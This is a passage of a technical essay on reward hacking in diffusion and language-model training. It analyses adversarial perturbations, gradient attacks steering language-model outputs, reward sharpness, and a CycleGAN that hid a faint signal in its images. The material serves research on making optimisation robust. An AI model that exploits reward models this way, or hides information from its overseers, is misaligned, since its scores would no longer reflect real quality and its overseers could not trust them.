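The difference between images and text is easier to see in bits. Picking one of N possible changes takes log₂ N bits, or yes-or-no decisions. The figures below are simple arithmetic, not published results, and assume a 512 × 512 colour image, a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

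| Permitted change | Bits of choice |
|---|---|
| Image: each colour value moves by at most 8 of 256 levels | about 3.2 million |
| Image: each colour value moves by at most 1 level | about 1.2 million |
| Image: as in the first row, but each 8 × 8 block must change uniformly | about 50,000 |
| Text: replace one token | about 23 |
| Text: replace ten tokens | about 210 |
| Text: replace everything | about 3,100 |

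In the first row, each of the image's 786,432 values has 17 options (no change, or a shift of up to 8 levels up or down), which is 4.09 bits per value. A single replacement in the text has about 10 million options, because any of the 200 positions can take any of 49,999 other tokens.

Specifying one of the barely visible changes to a picture takes about a thousand times as many bits as specifying one of all possible 200-token texts, including nonsensical ones. Texts would need to be about 206,000 tokens long, the length of a long novel, for the number of possible texts to match the first row.

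The count ignores several limits on images, but images still allow more small changes than text when these are included. Colour values can't go below 0 or above 255, so a very dark or very bright value can change in fewer ways. Even if every value were at one of the two limits, about 2.5 million bits would remain. Many image networks also shrink their input. CLIP's vision encoder in the experiments above took pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, which leaves 150,528 values, about 615,000 bits and an alignment factor of 388 instead of 887.

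Correlation between pixels is a bigger problem. Neighbouring pixels in natural pictures tend to have similar values, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that the correlation increases with image size. An attacker can ignore this and change pixels independently, but a generator that has learned to make natural pictures may not be able to. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) describes a consistent finding of earlier work that when natural data lie on a thin surface within the space of all inputs, adversarial changes tend to point away from that surface. A generator may rarely leave the surface, and one that works in latents has fewer numbers to choose. The row with 8 × 8 blocks is a crude allowance for this, reducing the image to 50,000 bits, which is still 16 times the total for the text.

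The count's main limitation is that it measures how many changes an optimizer can choose from, but not how much it can gain from them. In the linear network, all 3.2 million bits of choice affect the output through a single sum, and most choices give almost the same result.

If the effects of the 10 million possible token replacements in the text on the score follow a bell curve, the best replacement would be roughly 5 standard deviations above the average, while the best change to the image is 887 times as strong as a typical random one. But this comparison makes text look harder to exploit than it is, because a single token usually matters far more to a score than a single colour value. Replacing "safe" with "lethal", for example, can change the meaning of a whole answer.

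### What counts as a small change to a text

For images, limiting the size of the change is at least a workable convention, but text has no equivalent that everyone accepts. In their survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2018) point out that studies of adversarial examples in text have to deal with discrete input, and do so in different ways.

The simplest measure of how much a text has changed is the number of tokens that differ, but it is often misleading. Adding "not" to "the treatment is safe" changes one token and reverses the meaning. A careful paraphrase may replace nearly every token without changing a reader's opinion, yet it counts as a much larger change.

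One could instead compare the vectors that a language model assigns to the two texts, and call the change small if the vectors are close. This handles paraphrases better, but the measure of similarity then depends on a network. If that network shares weaknesses with the reward model, it might miss the same differences, or rate two texts as similar when people would judge them very differently.

The remaining test is whether people notice a relevant difference. It is expensive, and its result depends on what they are judging. Changing "about 40" to "41" matters in an invoice but hardly at all in a story. By this measure, the small changes to a text are all the rewordings that readers would find equally good. If a 200-token text had 20 places where a writer could choose among four equally good wordings, those choices would amount to 40 bits. If every token had one equally good alternative,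 they would amount to 200 bits.

Premise 1 holds whichever definition one picks. The small changes to a 200-token text are a subset of all possible texts of that length, so they amount to at most 3,100 bits. For outputs of ordinary length, an image allows many more small changes than a text does, even when its changes are restricted to uniform blocks. The definition affects only the size of the difference.

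### Whether being discrete matters in itself

An image offers many more bits than text, and its values vary almost continuously. These two differences are easy to confuse. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, Fort (2025) tested which one makes a network easier to manipulate, using language models, where the same position in a prompt can be attacked either as a discrete token or as a continuous vector.

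Fort hypothesizes that an attack succeeds when the attacker controls enough of the input relative to how much of the output the attack has to determine. This would make a typical image classifier easy to attack, because it takes in 150,528 numbers and picks one of 1,000 classes, which is only about 10 bits. With a language model, an experimenter can vary both amounts. The attacker controls the first a tokens of a prompt and tries to make the model continue with a particular sequence of t tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each extra target token adds about 15.6 bits to what the attack must determine.

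For the continuous attack, Fort changed the model's activations. The first layer of a language model turns each token into a list of numbers. The smallest model in Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI, has 70 million parameters and uses 512 numbers per token. Fort added a perturbation to the lists for the first *a* tokens and adjusted it with derivatives for up to 300 steps, until the model produced the target. The prompts and targets were random tokens. For each *a*, Fort then found the target length at which the success rate fell to 50%.

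The number of output tokens an attacker could determine grew in proportion to the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controlled. In a model with 70 million parameters, controlling one token's activations determined about 24 output tokens. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, controlling eight tokens' activations determined about 900.

For the discrete attack, Fort replaced the tokens themselves in a 40-token prompt to the 70-million-parameter model. The search tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position, kept the one that made the target most likely, and moved on to the next. Reaching a 50% success rate took 11.7 replaced tokens for a target of one token, 16.7 for two and 33.4 for four. Controlling one output token took about 8 input tokens on average.

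The continuous attack is about 200 times as strong per input token, but it also lets the attacker control far more bits. The activations store each number with 16 bits, so one token's activations hold 8,192 bits, while the choice of a token provides only 15.6 bits.

| 70-million-parameter model | Changing activations | Replacing tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens needed to control one output token | about 1/24 | about 8 |
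| Bits available per input token | 8,192 | 15.6 |
| Input bits needed to control one output bit | 21.7 | 8.3 |

Counted in bits, the gap shrinks from a factor of 200 to a factor of 2.6 and now favours the tokens. (An earlier version, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023), describes the two as within a factor of two, but its figures also give 2.6.) Fort attributes the remaining difference to the model's training, in which it received tokens and never arbitrary lists of numbers.

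The number of input bits needed to control one output bit through the activations was also fairly stable across models. It ranged from 15 to 25 within the Pythia family, although the largest model had 40 times as many parameters as the smallest, but Phi-1, a Microsoft model, needed 49.

The comparison between tokens and activations is less certain because it comes from one small model and targets of at most four tokens. It also assumes 16 useful bits per activation number. Fort suspects that the model doesn't use all of them, and if only about 6 mattered, the two attacks would be equally efficient. On the other hand, the token search chooses one token at a time and can miss combinations that work better together, so a more thorough search would probably make tokens look even more efficient.

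A more serious limitation here is that neither attack was restricted to small changes. Fort put no bound on how far the activations could move, and the replacement tokens could be anything. The experiment therefore measures how much control an input gives an attacker, but not how much of that control is possible with changes a reader wouldn't notice.

Even so, the result undermines the idea that discreteness itself protects text, because a discrete input gave an attacker at least as much control per bit as a continuous one. Image files are discrete too, with 256 levels for each colour value, and that hardly protects classifiers. Discreteness may matter mainly because it leaves text with fewer bits. It also stops an optimizer from following a derivative to the best change, which makes that change harder to find but no less effective.

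A text gives an attacker fewer bits to work with than an image does, but it may still give enough to control a reward model's score. The model returns a single number, and picking one of 1,000 distinguishable scores takes only about 10 bits. If Fort's rates for tokens carried over to a text reward model, which nobody has shown, an attacker could set the score at will by replacing five to eight tokens, a small part of a 200-token answer. Most of the millions of extra bits in an image would then be unnecessary, and any advantage text had would come from readers tending to notice five stray tokens but overlook a faint pattern in the pixels.

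## Differentiable rewards and what their gradients give an optimizer

A barely visible change can do harm only if the optimizer finds it. According to premise 2, the optimizer can find it without searching, because the reward model is differentiable and a single gradient calculation gives the small change that raises the score most.

### From a score to a change in the weights

In reward backpropagation, the generator makes an image x from a prompt c and starting noise, and the reward model gives it a score r(x, c). Backpropagation then computes the gradient of that score back through the reward model and the generator.

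A differentiable reward model gives an optimizer the gradient g = ∂r/∂x, the derivative of the score r with respect to the picture x. For a 512 × 512 picture, g has 786,432 entries, one per colour value, and each is the rate at which the score would rise if that value increased slightly. Someone who could only query the reward model would have to estimate g by nudging each value in turn and rescoring the picture. Backpropagation computes all the entries at once and takes about as much computation as scoring the picture a few times.

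In Stable Diffusion, the next stage back is the decoder. Passing g through it gives the derivative with respect to the 16,384 numbers of the latent. Then come the denoising steps. In a flow-matching model, each step computes

zᵢ₋₁ = zᵢ − hᵢ · vθ(zᵢ)

where zᵢ is the array with i steps still to go, hᵢ the size of the step, and vθ the output of the network with weights θ. Going back through this step multiplies the derivative by

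I − hᵢ · ∂vθ/∂zᵢ

where I is the identity matrix. Every step uses the weights, so every step contributes a term to the derivative with respect to θ. Training adds up these terms and moves the weights in the direction that raises the score.

The picture itself does not move along g. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the weights, a small training step of size η changes the picture by about

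η · J · Jᵀ · g

The factor J Jᵀ keeps the parts of g that the generator can easily produce by changing its weights and suppresses the rest. A developer can therefore compute the most effective pixel pattern exactly and still fail to make the generator produce it.

Passing the derivative back through the whole chain of sampling steps takes an enormous amount of memory in a large model, because the backward pass needs the network's intermediate results from every step. The derivative can also grow on the way back. If each step increased it by 10%, it would be over 100 times its original size after 49 steps. Clark and colleagues saw the derivative explode as they passed it through more steps. Capping its size helped only partly, and the results got worse once they went beyond the last 10 steps. Passing it through only the last step worked well, partly because the generator uses the same weights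 at every step, so training on the last step also changed the earlier ones.

Still, training only the last few steps may not be enough, since every step contributes to the picture, as *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out. Newer methods differentiate a few steps spread over the whole process. In *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026), Wang, Niu and colleagues first run all 25 steps without derivatives and store the arrays. They then re-run a few steps with derivatives on and treat the others as constants. The reward model still scores the real final picture. Memory depends only on how many steps they re-run, and the derivative passes through at most one of the stretching factors above.

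Policy gradient and backpropagation through all the sampling steps both estimate how the average score changes with the weights, provided they use the same random sampling steps. Policy gradient is slower because it gets only one number from each picture, while backpropagation gets one per colour value. With unlimited samples, the two methods would push the weights in the same direction, though this does not apply exactly to truncated backpropagation, which estimates only part of the derivative. Derivatives therefore help an optimizer find a weakness in the reward model faster, but they do not create the weakness.

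### Where the chain breaks for text

Randomness is not what stops derivatives in text, because many diffusion models also draw at random in every step. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, deal with this by writing each draw as

xₜ₋₁ = μθ(xₜ) + σₜ · ε

where μθ is the centre of the bell curve, σₜ its width, and ε random noise that does not depend on the weights. For any fixed ε, a small change in the weights moves the result slightly, so there is a derivative.

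We can write the choice of a token in a similar way. The language model gives every token i in its vocabulary a logit ℓᵢ, a number that is higher for more probable tokens. If we add independent random noise gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ) to each logit, where uᵢ is uniform between 0 and 1, and pick the token with the largest total, we reproduce the model's probabilities exactly. But a small change in the logits usually leaves the chosen token the same and occasionally switches it to another. The derivative of the choice is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the switches, so backpropagating through it gives no useful gradient for the weights.

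A text reward model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the model's score is differentiable with respect to those numbers. The obstacle is that the gradient can't pass from the embedding back to the logits.

Gumbel-softmax, a relaxation from 2016, restores a link by replacing the winner with a blend:

yᵢ = exp((ℓᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ℓⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The reward model then receives the average of all the embeddings, weighted by y. The temperature τ controls how sharp the blend is. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one token, but the derivative is usually close to zero and occasionally huge. At a high temperature, the derivative avoids these extremes, but the reward model scores blends such as 60% "cat" and 40% "dog", which no text can contain and the reward model never saw in training. A language model trained this way could learn to exploit blends, and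 its gains might vanish once it had to produce real tokens. The relaxation allows arbitrarily small changes to text, which are normally impossible, but only while the language model is being trained.

A common compromise, called straight-through, gives the reward model the real token but computes the gradient through the blend, so the derivative is wrong by an unknown amount. Some image methods use the same trick. LeapAlign scores the real picture but replaces the long chain of denoising steps with two big jumps when computing the gradient. Wang and colleagues observed that the reward could collapse when the jumps missed the real picture by too much. An inaccurate derivative can therefore stop an optimizer from raising the score at all.

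Relaxed text also has practical drawbacks. The blend only makes sense if the reward model and the generator use the same vocabulary. Each token also depends on all the earlier ones, so in a 200-token answer the derivative has to pass back through up to 200 choices.

The gradient is more useful to someone attacking one finished text than to a developer training a language model. Swapping a token with embedding e for one with embedding e′ changes the score r by roughly (e′ − e) · ∂r/∂e, and one backward pass gives this estimate for all 10 million single replacements in that answer. The estimate is rough, because a swap is a large change and the derivative only describes small ones. The attacker can use it to narrow the search but still has to score the most promising swaps.

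Rewards for images are not always differentiable either. The reward that Black and colleagues used for prompts of the form "n animals" relied on a written description of the picture, and generating that description blocked the gradient, just as it does in text generation. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that in such cases the developer must first train a differentiable stand-in for the reward, which needs extra data and can be difficult. JPEG compression is not differentiable in the usual software, so Clark and colleagues used a differentiable version.

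Premise 2 is therefore true of widely used preference models such as HPSv2, but it does not cleanly distinguish images from text. The clearest difference is that a developer can pass the reward's exact derivative back to an image generator's weights, but needs an approximation for a language model.

### Reward sharpness

Kim and Sim have the most direct evidence that these derivatives lead to reward hacking. Their hypothesis is that a reward model agrees best with people where its score changes gently around a picture, and that optimizers exploit the places where it changes steeply. They define reward sharpness as

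S = E[ r(x) − min r(x + ε) ], with ‖ε‖ < ρ

The minimum runs over every change ε smaller than ρ, and E averages over pictures. S is thus the average drop in score when each picture moves to the worst spot in its neighbourhood. Finding that spot exactly would take a long search, so they take one step of length ρ against the derivative:

S ≈ E[ r(x) − r(x − ρ · g/‖g‖) ]

If ρ is small, this is about ρ times the average length of g. S measures drops in reward, while hacking raises it, but to first order in ρ the largest possible gain and drop are equal.

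They then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with Clark and colleagues' method, tracking the reward's sharpness and the scores from two held-out reward models, PickScore and ImageReward. As the reward became sharper around the generator's pictures, both scores tended to fall. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward.

This is weak evidence that sharpness causes hacking. The measurements come from the course of training, and any two quantities that drift steadily during a run will correlate strongly. Longer training could make pictures worse and also move them to places where the reward happens to be steep. A better test would compare pictures from the same point in training and check whether people like those with a sharper reward less. Kim and Sim report that they prefer the one-step approximation because it correlates best with how well the reward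 model generalizes. Choosing the measure this way makes the correlation look somewhat better than it would with a measure fixed in advance.

The one-step formula can also miss a sharp peak in the reward because it measures slope. If a generator had climbed to the top of a narrow spike, the derivative there would be zero, so the first-order estimate of sharpness would be at its lowest when the exploit was complete.

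### Optimizing a flattened reward

If sharpness does cause hacking, optimizing a less sharp version of the reward should reduce it. Kim and Sim's flattened reward gives each picture the lowest score in its neighbourhood instead of its own. A picture on a narrow spike then gets a low score, because pictures right next to it score low.

They flatten in two ways. One shifts the finished picture by a distance ρ in the direction that lowers its score fastest. The other shifts the generator's weights by a distance ρ_w in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and makes the picture with the shifted weights. Training then maximizes

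E[ r( x₀(θ + ε_θ) + δ, c ) ]

where ε_θ is the shift in the weights and δ the shift in the picture. The weight shift comes from sharpness-aware minimization, a technique for finding settings of a network that still work when its weights change a little. It needs a derivative before it can make the shifted picture, so it should roughly double the work per update.

Some of their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPSv2 benchmark's test prompts are below. Training optimized the HPSv2.1 score, and the other two scores are held out. DRaFT-LV is Clark and colleagues' version that uses only the last denoising step and averages over several noise samples. AlignProp passes the derivative back through a random number of steps, from none to all 50.

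| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT-LV, flattened reward | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

Flattening improved all the scores, but it helped AlignProp more than the two stronger methods, ReFL and DRTune. With ReFL, which scores a quick prediction of the final picture instead of the picture itself, HPSv2.1 rose from 34.95 to 35.81 and PickScore from 21.96 to 22.13. With DRTune, from *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, PickScore rose only from 21.91 to 21.92.

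Flattening may have produced these gains mostly by repairing the optimization, rather than by reducing hacking. If it worked by removing exploits, one would expect the optimized score to rise less than before and the held-out scores to rise more, but all three rose. Ordinary AlignProp barely raised its own target, from 23.57 to 24.93, while ReFL reached 34.95. Ordinary AlignProp's training seems to have been failing to optimize, perhaps because the derivative exploded as it passed back through many steps. The only sign of hacking in its results is a PickScore slightly below the untrained generator's, and its ImageReward rose.

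Kim and Sim also tested the two kinds of flattening separately. AlignProp's baseline HPSv2.1 here was 25.12, a little above the figure in the main results. Shifting only the picture raised it to 30.98, shifting only the weights raised it to 31.56, and doing both raised it to 32.02. So shifting only the weights gave most of the benefit, although the argument about adversarial examples concerns small changes to the picture. This may still support their argument, since shifting the weights changes the picture in ways the generator can produce, and those are the changes training could exploit. But making a network less sensitive to its own weights can also help training for reasons unrelated to the reward model.

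The picture shift is also puzzlingly small. The best ρ was 0.01. If this is the length of the whole change, as in the formula, a typical colour value on a scale from 0 to 1 moves by about 0.00001, or one three-hundredth of a brightness level in an ordinary image file. The derivative should then be almost the same at the shifted picture as at the original. Unless the code measures size differently, it is hard to see how this shift alone could raise AlignProp's score by almost 6 points.

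Another weakness is that the judges, PickScore and ImageReward, may share HPSv2's blind spots. Kim and Sim acknowledge that model-based scores are imperfect, and they also asked 17 people to compare pictures from two larger generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. Between 57% and 68% of the choices favoured the flattened version, depending on the generator, the training method and whether the question was about looks or match to the prompt. They describe this study as too small for definitive conclusions. It supports the claim that the method makes better pictures, but it doesn't test why it does.

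A generator can also go wrong under a reward with no steep places. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) used derivatives to steer FLUX.1-dev, a large flow-matching model, while it was sampling. One of its rewards was the average amount of blue in the picture minus the average amounts of red and green. The derivative of this reward is the same for every picture, so there are no spikes to flatten. Plain steering still produced blue pictures that lost parts of the prompt, such as the artist or the candles, because the reward did not measure how well a picture matched the prompt and the steering was strong enough to push those parts out. Damping the steering kept the pictures very blue and restored the missing parts.

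### Hacking without derivatives

Reward hacking doesn't require the reward's derivatives. Black and colleagues used policy gradient, with only reward scores, to train the generator that put the misspelt lettering above the turtles.

They found a more extreme case when the reward was a picture's size as a JPEG file, so pictures that compressed poorly scored well. Stable Diffusion, prompted with the names of 398 kinds of animal, learned to add sharp edges and high-frequency noise, meaning brightness that varies rapidly from pixel to pixel. With enough training, the animals disappeared and only noise remained. Clark and colleagues optimized a similar reward using its derivatives, and their pictures also filled with complex, high-frequency detail.

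File size is calculated by a formula, not learned, and noise really is hard to compress, so the generator did not exploit an error in the reward. The result is still relevant because policy gradient found fine pixel patterns using only one number per picture, and one would expect an optimizer to need derivatives for that. But noise of almost any kind makes a JPEG file larger, while an adversarial pattern for a reward model needs the right sign at hundreds of thousands of positions, which is much harder to find by trial and error. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that derivatives matter for that kind of exploit.

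An optimizer that uses a reward's derivatives can still raise the reward less than one that doesn't. For the prompt "wolf", Black and colleagues compared their policy-gradient method with universal guidance, a variant of classifier guidance, applied here to the aesthetics predictor. The average aesthetic score was 5.95 for the untrained generator, 6.14 with guidance and 6.63 after policy-gradient training on 20,000 scored pictures. Guidance also took almost two minutes per picture, compared with four seconds for ordinary sampling.

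Kang and colleagues compared the two kinds of training more directly, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with three random seeds. When they optimized the aesthetic score, ReFL and DRaFT, which use the reward's derivatives, reached high values, but their images matched the prompts much less closely and became much less varied. DDPO, a policy-gradient method, did not reach a comparable score, yet the variety of its images also collapsed quickly. This fits the idea that derivatives mainly speed up optimization.

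In another experiment, the optimizer could query the aesthetics predictor only a limited number of times and had no access to its gradients. The methods that need gradients learned their own approximation of the predictor. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets. ImageReward measures how well the images still match their prompts.

| Method | Uses derivatives | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
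|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | no | 6.63 (0.45) | −1.35 (1.30) |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | yes | 7.80 (0.11) | −1.69 (0.64) |
| SEIKO-UCB | yes | 7.49 (0.18) | −1.08 (0.96) |
| SQDF-Bootstrap | yes | 7.87 (0.11) | 1.14 (0.08) |

PPO did about as much damage as the two SEIKO variants, which send derivatives through the whole sampling process, and reached a lower aesthetic score. If derivatives were the cause, PPO should have done the least damage, because it doesn't use the reward's derivatives. Results vary too much between seeds, though, to rank these three methods on ImageReward. SQDF, Kang and colleagues' own method, also uses derivatives and got the highest aesthetic score without the damage. It passes the derivative through only one denoising step at a time, gives early steps less weight and reuses earlier images. All four methods had a KL penalty, so the penalty alone does not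 explain the difference.

The aesthetics predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so an image that doesn't match its prompt gets no penalty. The poor match to the prompt in these experiments is therefore mostly due to an incomplete reward, and it would happen even if the predictor measured beauty perfectly.

### Recent results with reward backpropagation

Results from the latest backpropagation methods can help show whether derivatives make hacking inevitable. Wang and colleagues trained three flow-matching generators on HPSv2.1 for 250 or 300 updates. They compared their own three methods with ReFL, DRaFT-LV, DRTune and LeapAlign, scoring the images on 400 held-out prompts. Four other scores came from reward models not used in training.

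Every method raised all four held-out scores on every generator. For FLUX.1-dev, the method that did best on the optimized score raised HPSv2.1 from 0.302 to 0.413 (30.2 to 41.3 on the scale Kim and Sim use), PickScore from 22.59 to 23.78, and ImageReward from 1.01 to 1.49. The overall score on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the right objects, numbers, colours and positions, rose from 63.3 to 69.9. GenEval checks facts about the picture instead of predicting what people prefer, so it is less likely to share the blind spots of a preference model.

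These runs were short, however. Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 2,500 updates, and Stiennon and colleagues' summarizers also improved under light optimization before they got worse. Wang and colleagues' results therefore show that a developer can use exact derivatives for a while and get pictures that do better on several independent scores. They don't show where quality peaks or how steeply it falls afterward.

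## Whether optimized generators make invisible changes or visible artifacts

An optimizer that follows a reward's gradient could raise the score by adding a pattern too faint to see or by changing the picture visibly. The argument about adversarial examples depends on the faint patterns. Premise 3 is that such patterns exist for image rewards, and premise 4 is that training leads a generator to produce them. Researchers can test premise 3 without a generator by searching for imperceptible changes to a finished picture that raise its score.

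### Attacks on finished pictures

The most careful attacks target no-reference quality metrics, which predict how good a picture looks without comparing it to an undistorted original. Like a reward model, such a metric gives a picture a score meant to match human ratings. *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics* (2024) counts an attack as successful if the score rises but the visual quality does not improve, and concludes that the change should be invisible. That doesn't quite follow, because ugly noise that raises the score would also count.

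Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, dealt with this by asking people. For an original picture x₀ with human rating q₀, they looked for the picture x that maximizes

−D(x, x₀) + λ · ( f(x) − q₀ )²

where f is the metric under attack, D a standard measure of how different two pictures look, and λ a weight. With a small λ the picture hardly changes, and with a large one the score moves further but the change may become visible. They made a series of pictures with different λ, rounded them to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file, and showed each one beside its original. A change counted as invisible if people failed to tell the two pictures apart 75% of the time. From the invisible ones they kept the picture whose score had moved most.

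All four tested metrics were vulnerable, including three learned from data. So invisible changes that mislead an image score exist, and they survive rounding. But a picture that fooled one metric did not fool the others. If reward models behave the same way, a held-out reward model should catch this kind of hack.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also show that a bound borrowed from work on classifiers can be too loose for reward models. Changing each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels left the content of a photograph intact but covered it in visible noise. This noise doesn't change a classifier's correct answer, but it does reduce the photograph's quality, so such an attack on a reward model lowers the gold reward while raising the proxy.

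*Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues, 2023) tested 15 metrics against nine attacks and found that some metrics resisted well. Three of the attacks use universal perturbations, which a generator could also learn. The study estimated the damage to the pictures with simple formulas that compare pixels, so it is weaker evidence about whether people would see the changes. *IOI* (2024) introduces a one-step attack designed to be invisible in video. It adjusts rival attacks to the same speed and score gain before comparing how good the attacked videos look.

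CLIP, the caption-matching network, is closer to the rewards that developers use. Ganz and Elad (2024), in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, attacked it on editing tasks, where a picture should change to fit a written request. They compared correct edits made by a method called Imagic with the unedited pictures and pure random noise. The attack changed each colour value by at most 2 of 255 levels, lowering the scores of the correct edits and raising those of the unedited pictures and the noise. They repeated the test on a version of CLIP that they had trained further, partly on attacked pictures, to make it robust.

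| Picture | Ordinary CLIP | After attack | Robust CLIP | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct edit | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| Unedited picture | 0.274 | 0.355 | 0.181 | 0.187 |
| Random noise | 0.203 | 0.304 | 0.091 | 0.096 |

The requested edit raised the ordinary CLIP score by 0.029, while attacking the unedited picture raised it by 0.081, almost three times as much. Attacked noise scored as high as a correct edit. Ganz and Elad rely on the 2-level bound to keep the changes faint, which is probably reasonable for most photographs.

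The robust model's score hardly changed, so only some image-scoring networks have this weakness. Ganz and Elad trained the model on ordinary captioned pictures, which are plentiful, so it didn't need the extra human labels that worry Kim and Sim. A developer could perhaps train such a model further on human preferences, although this might undo its robustness.

In *FoCLIP*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked CLIP with fewer restrictions. They adjusted one picture until it matched the titles and artists of ten famous artworks at once. Its score averaged nearly 0.66, whereas even a picture that fits its caption well seldom scores above about 0.3. They describe the resulting picture as fairly clear, but they limited only the range of pixel values, not the distance from the original, so the score gain can't be compared with a known size of change. Converting such pictures to greyscale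 reduced the score sharply, which suggests that much of the gain depended on colour patterns.

There seems to be no published test of this kind on PickScore, HPSv2 or ImageReward. The closest is Kim and Sim's measurement of reward sharpness on HPSv2, which involved no viewers. CLIP is still a good guide to what such a test would find, because PickScore and HPSv2 are CLIP models fine-tuned on human choices, and the LAION aesthetics predictor takes CLIP's features as input. Some of CLIP's weakness very likely carried over to them, but how much is unknown.

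*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a preference model trained on about 5 million human votes between pictures from more than 100 generators. During training, the developers randomly altered brightness, contrast and saturation and added noise to every pixel, so that the score would depend less on low-level properties. This may help against accidental patterns, but it probably does little against patterns chosen to raise the score, since Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise barely protected a classifier.

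*FuseDream* (2021) optimizes a picture's average CLIP score over many copies that are randomly recoloured, shifted, resized or partly blanked. A pattern then has to fool CLIP on most of the copies, which is much harder than fooling it on one.

### What trained generators show

Reports of reward hacking describe visible changes in pictures from heavily optimized generators. If training exploited invisible patterns, the pictures would look much as they did before optimization.

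*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with each of five methods, using the same 1.5 million prompts. ReFL and DRaFT, which use the reward's derivatives, often produced over-detailed pictures with high-frequency noise. Five human raters per prompt then compared pictures from the researchers' own policy-gradient method with those from each of the other four methods, on 400 prompts. The table gives the scores on one of the two sets of test prompts.

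| Method | ImageReward (optimized) | Aesthetic score (held out) | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| Reward-weighted training | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| RAFT (diverged) | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |
| Policy gradient | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |

Reward-weighted training trains the generator on pictures from its original version, giving more weight to those that score well, while RAFT trains it on the best of its own recent pictures. People ranked ReFL, DRaFT and reward-weighted training in the opposite order from ImageReward. The held-out aesthetic score would not have revealed this, because it rated ReFL above the other two and above the original generator. The rankings don't show whether people liked ReFL's pictures less than the original generator's, and the method that came first was the researchers' own.

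*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that generators trained on human-preference rewards collapse to recurring styles, colours and visual templates. Training on GenEval's object checks did more damage. The objects were often right, but the backgrounds became simple or disappeared. A KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but at similar reward values the pictures had much the same faults with or without it. Adding a preference reward to GenEval brought the backgrounds back for a while, but the shortcuts could return with enough training.

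Oversaturated colours, another common complaint, are weak evidence of reward hacking. Liang and colleagues attribute the oversaturation to classifier-free guidance and train without it.

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, offer an explanation for the excess detail. They divide the denoising process into stages by tracking how quickly the noise recedes and how quickly the picture's meaning changes. In the last stage the layout is already fixed, so optimizing the reward there mostly amplifies local detail. Existing policy-gradient methods give every step the same final reward, so they keep optimizing these steps too. The resulting shortcuts include repetitive structures and exaggerated local patterns. This explanation would also fit DRaFT's noisy pictures, since the usual version of DRaFT passes the reward's derivative through only the last step.

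These faults don't all have the same cause. Backgrounds can go missing under GenEval without any weakness in a learned network, because GenEval doesn't check backgrounds. A generator can also collapse to one style without a flawed reward. Both changes are much larger than small perturbations, and they are consistent with a generator that has drifted away from the pictures that people judged. The structural faults that Hong and colleagues found in Janus-Pro's pictures are also visible.

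High-frequency noise is harder to classify. Zhang, Li and colleagues dropped the term D, which had kept each picture close to the original, and maximized each of the four metrics alone. In every case the pictures had higher scores and obvious distortions, although the optimization followed the same kind of derivative that had produced the invisible changes. Reward training doesn't limit the changes either, so the noise in ReFL's pictures could be an adversarial pattern that has grown until people can see it. If so, the noise comes from the mechanism behind premise 3, even though it is visible.

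Researchers are also much more likely to notice visible faults, since they usually discover reward hacking by looking at pictures or seeing held-out scores fall. An invisible pattern would leave the pictures looking normal and the held-out scores roughly flat, so the developer might mistake the higher reward for a modest real improvement. One could check for this by applying light compression or faint noise that people can't see to a trained generator's pictures, then measuring how much of the gain in reward disappears. A large loss would point to an invisible pattern. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a generator trained with a preference reward.

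### A network that hid a signal

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a clear case of a trained image network that learned to use a nearly invisible pattern. CycleGAN learns to translate between two kinds of picture. For example, one network turns an aerial photograph into a street map, and another turns the map back into a photograph. Training rewards the pair for recovering the original photograph, while a separate network penalizes maps that don't look real.

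A street map omits most of the detail in a photograph, so it should be impossible to recover the photograph accurately from the map. Yet the recovered photographs contained details, such as features on roofs, that were not visible in the map. The first network, which made the map, had stored them there as a faint high-frequency signal, and the second had learned to reconstruct them from that signal. Chu and colleagues compare this training procedure to training a generator of adversarial examples.

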